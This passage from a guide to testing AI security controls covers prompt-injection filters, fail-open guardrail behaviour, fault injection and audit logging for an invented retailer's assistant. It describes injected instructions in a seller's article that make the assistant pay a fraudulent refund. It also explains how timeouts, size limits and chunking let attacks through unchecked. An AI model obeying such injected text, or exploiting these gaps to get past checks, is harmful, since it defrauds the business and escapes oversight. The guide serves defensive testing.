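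The tester should therefore measure success within *k* attempts directly, as the share of tasks the attacker completes in *k* attempts or fewer, starting each task with a fresh account. In the earlier invented results for the automated search, with the control on and full feedback, that share was 11 of 20 within 800 attempts. With so few tasks, the interval runs from 34% to 74%. Narrowing it would require more tasks rather than more attempts at the same ones.

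A tester who has already run a fixed attack several times can use those runs to estimate its chance of success within *k* tries. If the attack succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An attack that succeeded in one of five runs has an estimated 40% chance within two tries. The tester then averages these estimates over all the attacks. The formula works only for values of *k* up to *n*, so a tester with five runs can't use it to estimate the chance of success within 20 tries. Five runs are weak evidence even about a single try, because an attack that fails all five could still have a success rate as high as 45%.

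### Comparing attack success rates

Readers often can't compare the retailer's attack success rate with rates from other tests, because the rates measure different things. For example, an attacker who makes 20 attempts on each of 20 tasks, and succeeds only on the last attempt each time, has a success rate of 5% per attempt (20 of 400) and 100% per task (20 of 20).

Two rates are comparable only if the testers used the same unit, goals, definition of success, attacks, number of attempts and way of judging the outcome. The application around the control also has to match, since a strict refund system or a model that resists attacks lowers the rate whatever the control does. In the competition described earlier, a larger share of submissions succeeded with a filter than without one, which shows how misleading a comparison can be when these conditions aren't met.

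An adaptive test can't use identical attacks on two controls, so the tester keeps the method, tasks and budget the same. The tester also runs the search several times on each control to see how much the results vary by chance.

With fixed attacks, the tester can make the comparison much more precise by matching results case by case. Suppose the control misses 30 of the 600 refund attacks before tuning and 20 afterwards. The interval for the miss rate is 3.5% to 7.0% before tuning and 2.2% to 5.1% afterwards. The tuning could still have made a difference even though these intervals overlap. In the log, 18 attacks got through both times, 12 only before the tuning, and two only after it. If the tuning had no effect, the 14 changes should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. The tuning therefore probably helped. This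 calculation (McNemar's test) treats the 14 attacks as unrelated, so the tester should check that the 12 aren't versions of two or three base attacks.

### When attacks are rare

Attacks are much rarer on the retailer's website than in the test, where the tester chose the mix of attacks and ordinary requests. This makes precision much lower on the website, but it doesn't change the miss rate or the false-alarm rate.

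If 0.1% of the 200,000 daily requests are attacks, the website receives 200 attacks and 199,800 legitimate requests a day. A control that detects 95% of attacks blocks 190 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also blocks 1,998 legitimate requests. Of the 2,188 blocks, under 9% are right, compared with 92% in the test. In general, if π is the share of requests that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

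precision = π*d* ÷ (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

| Share of requests that are attacks | Attacks blocked a day | Legitimate requests blocked a day | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,900 | 1,980 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 190 | 1,998 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 19 | 2,000 | 0.9% |

Low precision matters most if people have to review the blocks. At two minutes each, 2,188 reviews a day take 73 hours, which is full-time work for nine people. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in ten cases out of eleven may also stop looking carefully. If the assistant instead asks the customer to rephrase the question, the same precision may be tolerable.

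The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the blocks to be correct. With its sample of 5,000 ordinary requests, the retailer could establish a rate that low only if the control interrupted at most one of them.

A precision figure from a laboratory is therefore useless unless the reader knows what share of the test cases were attacks. SecureIQLab publishes precision for each of the 12 products in its web protection test, where just over half the cases were attacks. With that share, a control with the retailer's rates would have a precision of 99%. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is just as misleading on real traffic, because a control that blocked nothing would be 99.9% accurate on the retailer's website.

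#### Choosing the threshold

Many controls give each text a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more customers. The middle row of this invented table contains the results from the retailer's first run. The daily figures again assume 200 attacks.

| Threshold | Missed attacks (of 600) | False alarms (of 5,000) | Missed attacks a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
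|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 400 | 2 | 15,984 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 1,998 | 8.7% |
| 0.8 | 90 | 5 | 30 | 200 | 46% |

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If a missed attack costs the retailer $100 on average and a false alarm costs $1 in staff time and lost sales, the daily cost is $16,184 at the lowest threshold, $2,998 at the middle one and $3,200 at the highest. If a false alarm costs $2, the highest threshold becomes the cheapest. The calculation assumes that attackers keep sending the same attacks, but they will soon change them once they notice what gets through. The retailer therefore shouldn't rely on small differences in cost.

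If the tester tries several thresholds on the test cases and reports the best, the result partly reflects luck with those cases.

### Errors by AI judges

Payment records show whether an attack produced a refund, and a search for canaries finds most leaks of customers' data. But 400 of the retailer's attacks are meant to produce a false or harmful reply, and someone has to read each reply to decide whether the attack succeeded. Testers often give this job to a language model, called an AI judge, because it can grade thousands of replies cheaply.

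The judge makes the same two kinds of error as the control. Suppose it flags 32 of the 400 replies as successful attacks, or 8%. The tester knows from a set of replies graded by people that the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The corrected attack success rate is:

(share flagged − share of failures wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of successes caught − share of failures wrongly flagged)

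For the retailer, this gives (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. About 14 attacks succeeded. The judge caught about 13 of them, and its other 19 flags were mistakes. As a control improves, fewer attacks succeed and a larger share of the judge's flags are wrong. The corrected rate is also sensitive to the judge's false alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flagged 8% of failed attacks instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be zero.

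It is safer for people to check all 32 flagged replies and a random sample of the other 368. If they find no successes in a sample of 100, up to about 3% of the unflagged replies, or 11 in all, could still be successful attacks.

Changing the judge can change a result drastically. *Research Disclaimer*, an undated page from a company that sells AI security assessments, describes how models from three developers graded the same 86 records of apparent breaches. Google's model confirmed 67.1%, Meta's 43.0% and Anthropic's 41.9%. The page does not show the company's method, and the company has an interest in the result because it sells checks that use several judges. The two lower figures correspond to 37 and 36 of the 86 records, but no whole number out of 86 gives 67.1%. Google's model may have given no verdict on one record, since 57 out of 85 is 67.1%.

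The two lower percentages are nearly equal, but the two judge models could have confirmed entirely different records, since 37 and 36 add up to less than 86. The tester should therefore compare their verdicts reply by reply. Percentage agreement overstates how well judges agree when successes are rare. Two judges who each flagged 20 of 400 replies, with no overlap, would still agree on 90% of the replies.

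A judge may make different errors when the control is on than when it is off. For example, if the control replaces part of a harmful reply with an apology, the judge may mistake the apology for a refusal of the whole request. The graded set should include replies from both conditions, and neither the people nor the judge should know which condition a reply came from. The replies may also contain instructions written by an attacker, which could mislead the judge as they misled the model. The tester should record the judge's version and instructions with the rest of the test set-up, and regrade all the replies if either changes.

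### SecureIQLab's scoring scale

SecureIQLab combines blocking and logging in a single score. A product gets 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs in enough detail for an investigation, 75% for one that it blocks without a useful log, 25% for one that it only logs, and nothing for one that it neither blocks nor logs. Ignoring any weights, three very different products can all score 75 on the retailer's 600 refund attacks:

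| Product | Blocked and logged | Blocked only | Logged only | Neither | Score | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything, logs nothing | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Blocks and logs three quarters, misses the rest | 450 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Blocks and logs two thirds, logs the rest | 400 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 75 | 200 |

A product that scores 75 or more could be blocking every attack. The lowest block rate that could produce a score *S* is (*S* − 25) ÷ 75, so a product that scores 90 might block anywhere from 87% to 100% of attacks.

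SecureIQLab penalises silent blocking with good reason, because it leaves a security team unable to investigate an attack, connect it with other activity or satisfy an auditor. Logs also help against an attacker who keeps trying, since the retailer can't lock an account after five blocked messages if nothing records them. But the scale counts the loss of every log as equivalent to missing a quarter of the attacks, and SecureIQLab gives no reason for that weighting. A retailer whose own application keeps a good log would lose little from the first product's missing logs, but a great deal from the second product's missed attacks. Reporting the share of attacks blocked and the share logged separately would let each buyer decide how much weight to give each.

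SecureIQLab plans to weight the results by risk and by relevance to companies, but does not state the weights or the number of cases in each scenario. If all 24 attack scenarios counted equally, a product could fail every case in the three retrieval scenarios and still score 87.5. SecureIQLab also runs each case several times, but does not specify how it combines different outcomes. If a product blocks and logs an attack in three runs and misses it in two, its score for that case could be 100 by majority, 60 by average or 0 by the worst run.

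It is also unclear how the eight false-alarm scenarios affect the score. The scale describes how a product handles threats, so if it were applied literally, a product that correctly allowed a legitimate request without raising an alert would get no points. SecureIQLab presumably uses another rule for these scenarios. Buyers need to know what it is, because a product that blocked and logged everything would score 100 on the attacks.

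### Published results

Neither public programme seems to have published results for AI security controls by early October 2026. SecureIQLab's timetable and its entry in AMTSO's register both gave 20 July as the publication date, although the timetable allowed for delays. NSS Labs released its method in April without a date for results.

The closest published measurements come from SecureIQLab's test of 12 web protection products, nine of which scored 100% against prompt injection. SecureIQLab's announcement of that result did not give the number of injections, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the 100%. SecureIQLab also scored the AI results separately and excluded them from each product's overall security score. The 92.7% security score that F5 (2026) advertises from that test, against a group average of 86.8%, therefore does not measure how well its product stops prompt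 injection.

The false alarms in that test are more informative, because SecureIQLab gives the counts. On the same 1,452 legitimate requests, four products raised no false alarms, the median was nine, and the worst product raised 275, or 18.9%. At the retailer's volume, the median product would interrupt about 1,200 customer requests a day and the worst about 38,000. Even the four products with no false alarms could have a true rate of about 0.2%, or some 400 a day.

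Those 1,452 requests were ordinary web traffic. SecureIQLab tested the AI protection with only 35 legitimate requests. A product that handled all 35 correctly could still interrupt about 8% of such requests, or some 16,000 a day for the retailer.

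## Testing the control when the system slows or fails

The detection and false-alarm rates in the retailer's test hold only if the control finishes every check, which it may not do on a busy day. A control usually consists of several programs, running on different computers, that classify the text, supply the current rules, confirm who the customer is and store the log. When one of these programs is slow or down, the control may let through attacks that it blocked an hour earlier, even though nobody has changed its settings.

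### How a control stops checking

One cause is a timeout. Customers won't wait indefinitely for a reply, so a developer limits how long the application waits for each check, say to two seconds. If the check returns no verdict in that time, the application still has to handle the request, and the developer may not have thought hard about how.

A control may also skip a step on purpose, as in NSS Labs' example of a system that drops a classification step to stay responsive. A control that uses both a fast word filter and a slower language model might use only the filter when traffic is heavy. Every message would still get a verdict, so the log may look normal.

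Long inputs can cause a similar gap. A classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once. If the control checks only the text within that limit but the application sends the full input to the model, an instruction past the limit reaches the model unchecked.

If the identity service is down, the control can't check whether a question about a parcel comes from the customer who ordered it or from a stranger. It might rely on the last identity it received, treat everyone as a stranger, or skip the rules that depend on who is asking.

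NSS Labs calls such partial failures common in systems spread over many computers, but it reports no measurements. They are also easy to overlook. Customers complain within minutes if the whole assistant goes down, but they have no reason to complain if it keeps answering without the security check.

### Documented behaviour in current products

A control that can't finish a check either fails open, letting the request through, or fails closed, blocking it. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The application receives the answer with the normal success code and can tell that the filter didn't run only by checking the filtering section of the reply for an error message, which Microsoft advises developers to do.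 An application that checks only for blocked answers will treat an unfiltered answer as having passed the filter.

Google's Model Armor, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues attacked, can fail open or closed depending on the fault. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the platform skips the filter and carries on if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. But if the platform sends a request to a region that lacks the customer's template, which holds the filter settings, the request fails. In blocking mode, the platform still reports permission and quota errors. A tester who tried only a missing template would wrongly conclude that the product always fails closed.

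Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* for its guardrails describes categories of harm, including prompt injection, that a customer can set to "block" or "flag". If the model that does the checking doesn't respond, a "block" setting stops the request and a "flag" setting lets it through unchecked. This is reasonable, since a customer who only wants a record of attacks probably doesn't want an outage to stop the assistant. But that customer gets no record of attacks during the outage.

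None of the three companies' documents gives a rate for failed checks. Google Cloud says only that unscreened text can get through "occasionally".

Many companies instead connect their controls through an AI gateway, software that passes requests between an application and one or more models. In late 2025, TrueFoundry documented a gateway that let requests through by default if a guardrail failed. Its documentation from mid-2026 lists three settings. "Enforce" blocks a request if the guardrail finds a violation or fails to run. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets requests through when the guardrail fails. "Audit" lets everything through and logs the violations. TrueFoundry recommends starting with "Audit", moving to "Enforce But Ignore On Error", and using "Enforce" where compliance has to be strict. If a company stops at the second step, its control will work in a demonstration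 but won't block violations during a guardrail outage.

Defaults differ in other products, such as LangWatch's gateway, Mend's guardrail library for developers, and the plugin covered in cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, which connects an agent to the scanning service Prisma AIRS. LiteLLM, another gateway, documents what happens when Model Armor can't scan an attachment.

| Product | Default when a check can't run | Optional setting |
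|---|---|---|
| LangWatch, checks on answers | Replaces the answer with an error | Delivers the answer and logs a warning |
| Mend | Lets the request continue | Raises an error so that the application can stop |
| cdot65's plugin | Blocks the request | Lets the request through |
| LiteLLM, attachments over 4 MB | Blocks the request | Passes the attachment on unscanned |

A default can also hide the failure. Mend's library marks the check as failed but doesn't count it as a violation, so a dashboard that counts only violations would show few or no violations during an outage. According to NeuralTrust's documentation, the TrustGuard check lets requests through after a timeout or an error, and also if nobody has entered the service's address. If a developer forgets that setting, the control never runs. The smoke test in the retailer's plan would reveal this.

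"Fail closed" can mean several things even within one product. When a scan fails, cdot65's plugin blocks an incoming message and replaces an outgoing one with an error. If a scan fails before the agent starts work, the plugin records a block and adds a warning. The tester should check whether the agent stops at that point, because a warning may not be enough to stop it.

The application's code can override a control's safe default. According to AWS, Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models and guardrails, denies requests that exceed an account's quota and returns an error. If the retailer's developer wrote code that treats any error from the control as "no attack found", the application will fail open, whatever the control's vendor intended. The tester therefore has to run these tests on the whole application as well as the control.

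### Choosing what happens when a check fails

NSS Labs argues that when something goes wrong, a resilient system should neither block everything nor silently allow unsafe behaviour. The best response depends on what the customer asked for. A customer who asks about delivery times loses patience if the assistant refuses to answer, and an unchecked answer will rarely do much harm. But if the assistant wrongly pays a refund, the retailer may never get the money back.

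The application has several options between failing open and failing closed. In read-only mode, the assistant can look things up but can't change anything. The application can go further and disable all tools, so the assistant answers only from the help articles. The application can also hand the conversation to staff, if enough are available.

Another option is a simpler backup check, such as a word filter that runs on the retailer's own computers. But an attacker who can cause an outage then faces only this weaker check. The tester should therefore run the full set of attacks against the backup and report its miss rate separately.

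For the retailer, a sensible set of rules would be:

| Request | Response when a check can't finish | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A general question about delivery or returns | The assistant answers from articles that the retailer's staff wrote. | Refusing would annoy customers, and attackers can't easily edit these articles. |
| A question that needs a seller's article | The assistant answers without that article. | An attacker with a seller's account could have written it. |
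| The status of the customer's own order | The order system displays the status directly, without the model. | The order system can check the account without interpreting language. |
| A refund | The application sends the request to staff. | The retailer may be unable to recover the money. |

#### What 4% of timeouts would cost

Suppose the control checks each request once, catches 95% of attacks when it works, and times out on 4% of requests. If it fails open, its average detection rate falls to 91.2% (0.95 × 0.96). With 200 attacks a day, about eight more get through.

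The average understates the risk from repeated attempts. If 4% of checks time out at random, a message that the control would otherwise always block has a 50% chance of getting through within 17 attempts (1 − 0.96¹⁷). Locking the account after five blocked messages would reduce the chance to about 18% per account.

Timeouts also tend to cluster when traffic is heavy. If the retailer's 8,000 daily timeouts all fell in its busiest hour, with 20,000 requests, the control would time out on 40% of requests in that hour and catch only 57% of attacks. An attacker could exploit this just by attacking at a busy time of day.

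If an attacker can make 98% of their messages time out, the control catches about 2% of what they send (0.95 × 0.02). The 91.2% average would barely change if only a few attackers had learned to do this, so the retailer might not notice.

If the control fails closed instead, it refuses 8,000 requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate. At the earlier prices of $1 for each interrupted customer and $100 for each missed attack, this costs about $7,900 a day, excluding customers the control would have interrupted anyway. Failing open costs about $760 a day if timeouts affect attackers no more often than anyone else. But if every attacker can cause timeouts, up to 190 more attacks get through each day, costing up to $19,000. The cheaper choice therefore depends on whether attackers can cause the fault.

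Failing closed refuses more requests when each request goes through several checks. If there are four checks and each times out 4% of the time independently, about 15% of requests have at least one timeout, and the retailer would refuse about 30,000 requests a day.

Disabling the refund tool disrupts far fewer customers than refusing every affected request. If the system again runs one check per request and 3% of customers need a refund, 240 of the 8,000 customers whose check times out would have to wait for staff, while the rest could still get an answer. Disabling the tool protects the retailer's money, but customers could still get false replies, so the assistant should also leave out sellers' articles until the control recovers.

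### How to run the test

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. The tester does this in the sealed copy of the retailer's application, never on the live website.

1. **List the dependencies.** Include every service that the control needs, such as its classifier, policy service, identity service and log storage, as well as quotas, passwords and security certificates that can run out.
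2. **Write down the expected behaviour.** For each fault, the retailer states what customers should see, which tools should stop working, and who should receive an alert. It does so before the test, for the same reason that it sets pass criteria in advance.
3. **Record a baseline.** Measure detection, false alarms and delay with everything working.
4. **Inject one fault at a time.** Start with a short delay before cutting a service off completely, because an application may handle a clean outage well and a slow reply badly.
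5. **Send attacks and legitimate requests during the fault.** The attacks reveal whether the control fails open, and the legitimate requests show how many customers it refuses.
6. **Check the alerts.** Record how long it takes for an alert to reach a person and whether it identifies the right fault.
7. **Remove the fault and check recovery.** Repeat the smoke test and the same attacks until the results match the baseline.
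8. **Combine faults in pairs.** Start with the pairs that are likely to occur together or hide one another.

The tester injects most faults by placing a small relay program between the control and the service it depends on. The relay can delay replies, drop them or return errors.

This doesn't work when the filter and the model both run inside a vendor's cloud, because the tester can't reach the connection between them. The tester can ask the vendor for a way to simulate an outage. If the vendor doesn't provide one, the relay can send the application a copy of the documented error. With Azure OpenAI, that would be a normal-looking answer containing the message that filtering didn't run. The test shows whether the retailer's code detects the message, but not whether Microsoft's filter sends it in an outage.

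For each fault, the retailer's tester uses 200 attacks, each derived from a different base attack, and 200 ordinary requests. The attacks must be ones the control stopped in every baseline run, so that if one gets through, the likely cause is the fault rather than an ordinary miss. If none gets through, the upper limit on the miss rate for such attacks is about 1.5%, by the 3/*n* rule.

The tester sorts the results into four groups: checked and allowed, checked and blocked, unchecked and allowed, and unchecked and refused. Counting only blocks would mix requests that were checked and allowed with those that were allowed unchecked. With Model Armor, the tester can't tell these apart from the answer alone. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the AI testing software company Promptfoo, notes that the platform's answers don't include detailed results for each filter, so testers have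 to get these from Google's logs or by calling the filter directly.

Recovery needs its own test because a control may stay off after an outage ends. Applications often stop calling a service that keeps failing and try it again later, but faulty retry code may not resume the calls. Staff may also switch the control off during an outage and forget to switch it back on. Even without these mistakes, thousands of waiting requests may reach the control at once and overload it again.

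The eight conditions in the next table make 28 pairs, too many to test thoroughly. A slow policy service with failed logging is worth testing first, because the control could fail open without leaving a record. Peak load with an identity outage is another good choice, because customers who can't sign in will keep trying and add to the load.

### The eight conditions

The limits in this table are choices for the retailer, and another company might need stricter ones.

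| Condition | What the tester does | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load | Sends three times the traffic of the busiest hour, with attacks mixed in | The control checks every request that the application accepts. Other customers wait or get a message that the assistant is busy. |
| Added delay | Delays the control's verdicts by 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds | After two seconds, the application follows the rules for unfinished checks. |
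| Policy-service outage | Cuts the connection to the service that holds the rules | The control uses its last approved rules for up to an hour. After that, refunds go to staff. |
| Identity outage | Cuts off the identity service in the middle of conversations | The assistant answers general questions and shows nobody any order details. |
| Failed logging | Blocks the connection to the log storage | The control keeps records on its own disk and alerts staff. If the disk fills up, refunds go to staff. |
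| Very long session | Holds conversations of 200 messages, with the same attack at the start, middle or end | The control stops the attack wherever it appears. |
| Oversized input | Sends texts just under, at and far over the size limit, with the attack in different places | The control checks the whole text or rejects it. |
| Runaway agent loop | Makes the order tool reply "try again" to every call | The application stops the agent after ten tool calls and tells the customer. |

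The retailer allows no unauthorised refunds and no leaked canaries in any condition. An alert must reach staff within five minutes of a fault, and detection must return to its baseline within ten minutes of the repair.

#### Load and delay

The 20,000 requests in the busiest hour average about 5.6 a second. Each request needs four checks, so the control has to handle about 22 checks a second, or about 67 at three times the load.

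A cloud-based control may have a limit below that. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) describes separate quotas for requests per second and text per second. A test with short messages could stay under both, even if real traffic with long help articles would exceed the text quota. The tester should therefore use messages and articles of realistic length and find out which quotas apply to the retailer's account.

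Each check also takes time. Cloudflare estimates that its guardrails typically add about 500 milliseconds to a request, and more to large requests. If the retailer's four checks each took that long and ran one after another, a customer would wait an extra two seconds even when everything was working normally.

The report should give the median delay and the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of checks finish. An average or median can look acceptable while many checks time out. In these invented results, the application waits two seconds for a check and then fails open. For simplicity, each attack gets one check.

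| Checks a second | Median delay | 99th percentile | Checks that time out | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 0% | 95% |
| 25 | 0.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 0.5% | 94.5% |
| 50 | 0.9 seconds | 4 seconds | 4% | 91.2% |
| 75 | 1.9 seconds | 10 seconds | 45% | 52% |

The control works well at the retailer's usual peak of 22 checks a second. On a sale day with three times the traffic, it could miss close to half the attacks, although the median check would still finish in time. A longer time limit would reduce timeouts but make customers wait longer, so the tester should repeat the test with a few different limits.

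Companies also try to make an assistant feel faster by streaming, or displaying the answer as the model writes it. An output check then has to run before the answer is complete. In its default mode, Amazon's guardrail scans each part of the answer before releasing it. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, this adds some delay but is more accurate than the alternative, asynchronous mode.

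Cloudflare's guardrails don't support streaming, so what happens when an application requests it depends on the connection type. On one type, the gateway collects the whole answer and checks it before delivering it in one piece. On the other, it streams the answer to the customer, checks it and logs the result, but doesn't block anything. A retailer that turned streaming on after the test could therefore lose its output control without changing the control's settings. The test should use the same streaming setting and connection type as production.

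#### Long inputs and long sessions

Size limits worry security testers more than random timeouts, because an attacker can often choose the input's length. With LiteLLM set to ignore errors, a document over Model Armor's 4 MB limit reaches the model unscanned every time. Google's own integration doesn't scan documents at all, and Google Cloud tells customers to send them to Model Armor separately. If the retailer let sellers upload articles as files, the tester would have to test files both above and below the limit.

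Splitting a long text avoids cutting it off. Cloudflare divides long prompts and answers into chunks and checks each separately. But a boundary could fall in the middle of an attack, leaving neither chunk with the complete instruction. The tester can't see the boundaries, so it makes sense to place the same attack at many positions in the text. Checking each chunk separately also means that a few long inputs can add as much load as many short ones.

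Checking long conversations involves a tradeoff between speed and coverage. According to its 2025 documentation, TrueFoundry lets customers check either the latest message or the whole conversation, and recommends the first for better performance. Checking the whole conversation can catch an attack spread over several messages, but it requires processing far more text. If a customer sends 200 messages of 100 words each, checking each message once covers 20,000 words, while rechecking the whole conversation after every message covers about two million, not counting the assistant's replies.

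The tester runs the same attack in a new conversation and again after 199 harmless messages to measure the effect of length alone. The tester does the same with legitimate requests, since a control might block more of them as a conversation grows. NSS Labs wants detection to remain accurate under stress but doesn't say how accurate, so the retailer has to set its own limit, such as a drop in the detection rate of no more than two percentage points.

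#### Slowdowns and false alarms that attackers cause

Tests should include faults that an outsider can cause. NSS Labs tells buyers to ask how a system handles bursts of repetitive, malformed or nonsensical input. The retailer's tester sends such a burst from one account while ordinary customers use the assistant from other accounts. If the burst slows checks on the other accounts, an attacker could use it to try to get an attack from a second account past the control. A control that fails open would let that attack through, while one that fails closed would refuse everybody. Limits on each account's traffic reduce both risks, but the tester should also spread the burst over many accounts to see when those limits stop helping.

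An attacker can also shut out customers by provoking false alarms, without slowing anything down. A seller could add wording that resembles an attack to a help article. If the control blocks the whole request whenever the search returns that article, customers with ordinary questions get no answer. An article that appears in 2% of searches could stop 4,000 requests a day, assuming one search per request.

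The tester can measure this safely by putting one of the harmless look-alikes, such as a staff training text about prompt injection, in a seller's article. The control should drop only the suspicious passage and let the model answer from the others. The retailer also needs an alert that identifies the article, because a log of blocked customers would make the customers look responsible.

#### Runaway agent loops

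An agent can get stuck retrying a tool that keeps returning an error. Every attempt costs money and adds to the load on the control, so one stuck conversation can slow the checks on other conversations. NSS Labs expects products to have circuit breakers, which automatically and promptly stop a runaway process.

A cut-off that counts repeated calls to the same tool may miss an agent that alternates between two tools, so the tester should try both patterns. Like the refund limit, the cut-off has to work outside the model.

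Stopping an agent halfway can also lead to duplicate refunds. If the refund system pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, a restarted agent may request the refund again. The tester interrupts the agent at that exact point and checks that the simulated payment service records only one payment. The tester also includes legitimate long tasks, since a return of a dozen items may need more than ten tool calls. A cut-off strict enough to stop such a task would produce another kind of false alarm.

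### Gaps in the public test plans

Two of SecureIQLab's 32 scenarios put the control under stress. One sends oversized prompts meant to exhaust the system's computing resources, and the other sends a flood of requests to see whether the control enforces limits for each user. SecureIQLab also aims to assess how a product affects performance and whether it can handle production workloads. But no scenario makes the control's dependencies fail, so a product could pass all of them and still let every attack through whenever its classifier was down.

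SecureIQLab's use of default settings makes this omission more serious because defaults differ so much between products. In a laboratory where everything works, a control that fails open can get the same score as one that fails closed.

NSS Labs evaluates resilience separately, but its public summary doesn't list the faults it used. Buyers reading a resilience score should ask which services NSS Labs disabled, whether it sent attacks during the outage, and which failure setting the product used.

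The retailer can also ask its vendor these questions. NSS Labs considers it a red flag if a vendor can't describe how its product fails or answers that the system "has not failed in practice". For a critical control, NSS Labs also suggests that buyers may need a contractual commitment on how much of the time the control will work. Even if the vendor completed 99.9% of checks, about 800 of the retailer's 800,000 daily checks would go unfinished, so the contract should also specify what happens to those requests.

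## Testing governance requirements

Even a control that finishes every check will let some attacks through. The retailer may then have to explain to a customer, an auditor or a court why its assistant paid a refund it shouldn't have. It can do so only if it has the right records and nobody could have changed the control's rules without approval.

A vendor can answer most governance requirements with a document, such as a description of its logging. Even NSS Labs uses phrases like "minimal latency" where a test needs a number. A tester makes a requirement testable by stating what a particular person should be able to do with the system and how quickly.

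Many of these tests need fewer repetitions than attack tests. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, an article by the security firm NVISO, points out that the ordinary software around a model, such as authentication and rate limits, remains deterministic, so the same input gives the same result. If an administrator can change a rule without approval even once, the tester has found a fault and doesn't need a confidence interval.

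### Rebuilding an incident from the logs

The tester starts by staging a successful attack in the sealed copy of the application. A seller's article about returning headphones contains an instruction to the assistant to refund order 50931, which belongs to the attacker's customer account. When a customer with no connection to the attacker asks how to return headphones, the simulated payment service pays out $84. If the system stops the attack, the tester weakens the settings until it succeeds, because the exercise needs an incident.

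The tester then deletes the line from the article, as a real attacker might, and gives the logs to an investigator who did not run the attack. Using only the logs, the investigator has to determine which document contained the instruction, which policy applied to it and why the refund went through.

According to NSS Labs, a log should contain the original message, the retrieved passages and their sources, the user's identity and permissions, the policies applied and their versions, the model's output, any changes to it, the final reply and any actions that followed. This invented extract has the entries that matter here:

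| Time | Step | Logged details |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Message | Customer 1180 asks how to return headphones. |
| 14:02:12 | Retrieval | Articles 115 and 310 (staff) and article 877, version 3 (seller 42), each with its full text |
| 14:02:12 | Check on articles | Article 877 scores 0.64. Allowed under policy version 14, clause 3.2, which blocks sellers' articles above 0.8. |
| 14:02:14 | Tool call | The model requests a refund of $84 on order 50931. |
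| 14:02:14 | Check on tool call | Allowed under policy version 14, clause 5.1, which permits refunds up to $100. |
| 14:02:15 | Refund system | Paid to customer 2096. The request came from the assistant's own service account. |

The investigator can identify article 877 as the source because no other article mentions order 50931. If the log had recorded only the article's number, not its text, the investigator would have opened the current version and found nothing wrong.

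The refund went through for two reasons. First, the policy history shows that a manager, acting alone, had raised the threshold for sellers' articles from 0.5 to 0.8 twelve days earlier, after sellers complained about blocked articles. The control would have stopped this article under the old threshold. Second, the assistant requested the refund through its service account, which can refund any order. The refund system would have refused a request made with customer 1180's permissions. NSS Labs wants agents to inherit the user's permissions rather than the system's for this reason. Without the last log entry, the investigator would probably have blamed the threshold alone, and the retailer would have left the more serious fault in place.

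The logs can't show what happened inside the model. NSS Labs suggests logging an agent's reasoning, but a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. The order number that appears in both the article and the tool call is better evidence. Running the attack again may also be inconclusive, because the model can respond differently the second time.

An investigator who knows that the exercise involves an injection could guess some of the answers. The tester therefore supplies ten sessions: six attacks with different sources and causes, and four legitimate refunds. The tester writes down the correct answers beforehand. The investigator has an hour for each session and must answer all three questions correctly for every attack and clear every legitimate refund to pass. Ten sessions are too few to establish a low failure rate, but enough to reveal a detail that is always missing from the log.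 In a typical failure, the control, the application and the refund system have separate logs with no shared request number, so nobody can match their entries.

### Tests of policies, roles, alerts and logs

The numbers in this table are for the retailer to choose. The tester runs all the tests in the sealed copy, and the retailer's own staff receive the alerts.

| Test | Procedure | Pass criterion | Typical failure |
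|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing a block | Pick 20 blocked requests at random. Someone with only the logs and the policy history looks for the clause, its version and its approver. | The person finds all three for every request, within ten minutes each. | The log gives only a category, such as "unsafe content". |
| Unapproved change | An administrator without approval rights tries to raise the threshold through the web console, the programming interface and the settings files. | The control's decisions stay the same, and the log records every attempt. | The console requires approval, but the programming interface doesn't. |
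| Rollback | Install a policy that changes the decision on 20 prepared messages, then restore the old one. | All 20 decisions return to what they were within ten minutes. | Some servers keep using the new rules. |
| Role change | Move a support employee to the warehouse team while the employee is signed in to the assistant. | Within five minutes, the control stops showing the employee customers' addresses. | The open session keeps the old permissions until it ends. |
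| Alert | Make a canary appear in a stranger's chat on 20 occasions, including nights and weekends. | Someone on duty acknowledges each alert within five minutes. | The alert goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at night. |
| Altering the log | An administrator tries to edit, delete and backdate entries, and to switch logging off. | Each attempt fails and raises an alert. | The console blocks the change, but the administrator can delete the stored files. |
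| Personal data in the log | Paste invented card numbers and addresses into the chat, then search logs, exports and alerts for them. | No full card number appears anywhere, and only authorised investigators can read the addresses. | The control removes the card number from the message but logs the original. |

#### Policies and approvals

A log entry for a blocked request can cite a clause that did not cause the block, especially if a language model wrote the explanation afterwards. To check, the tester switches off the cited clause in the sealed copy and resends the request. If the control still blocks it, either another clause also applied and was missing from the log, or the explanation was wrong.

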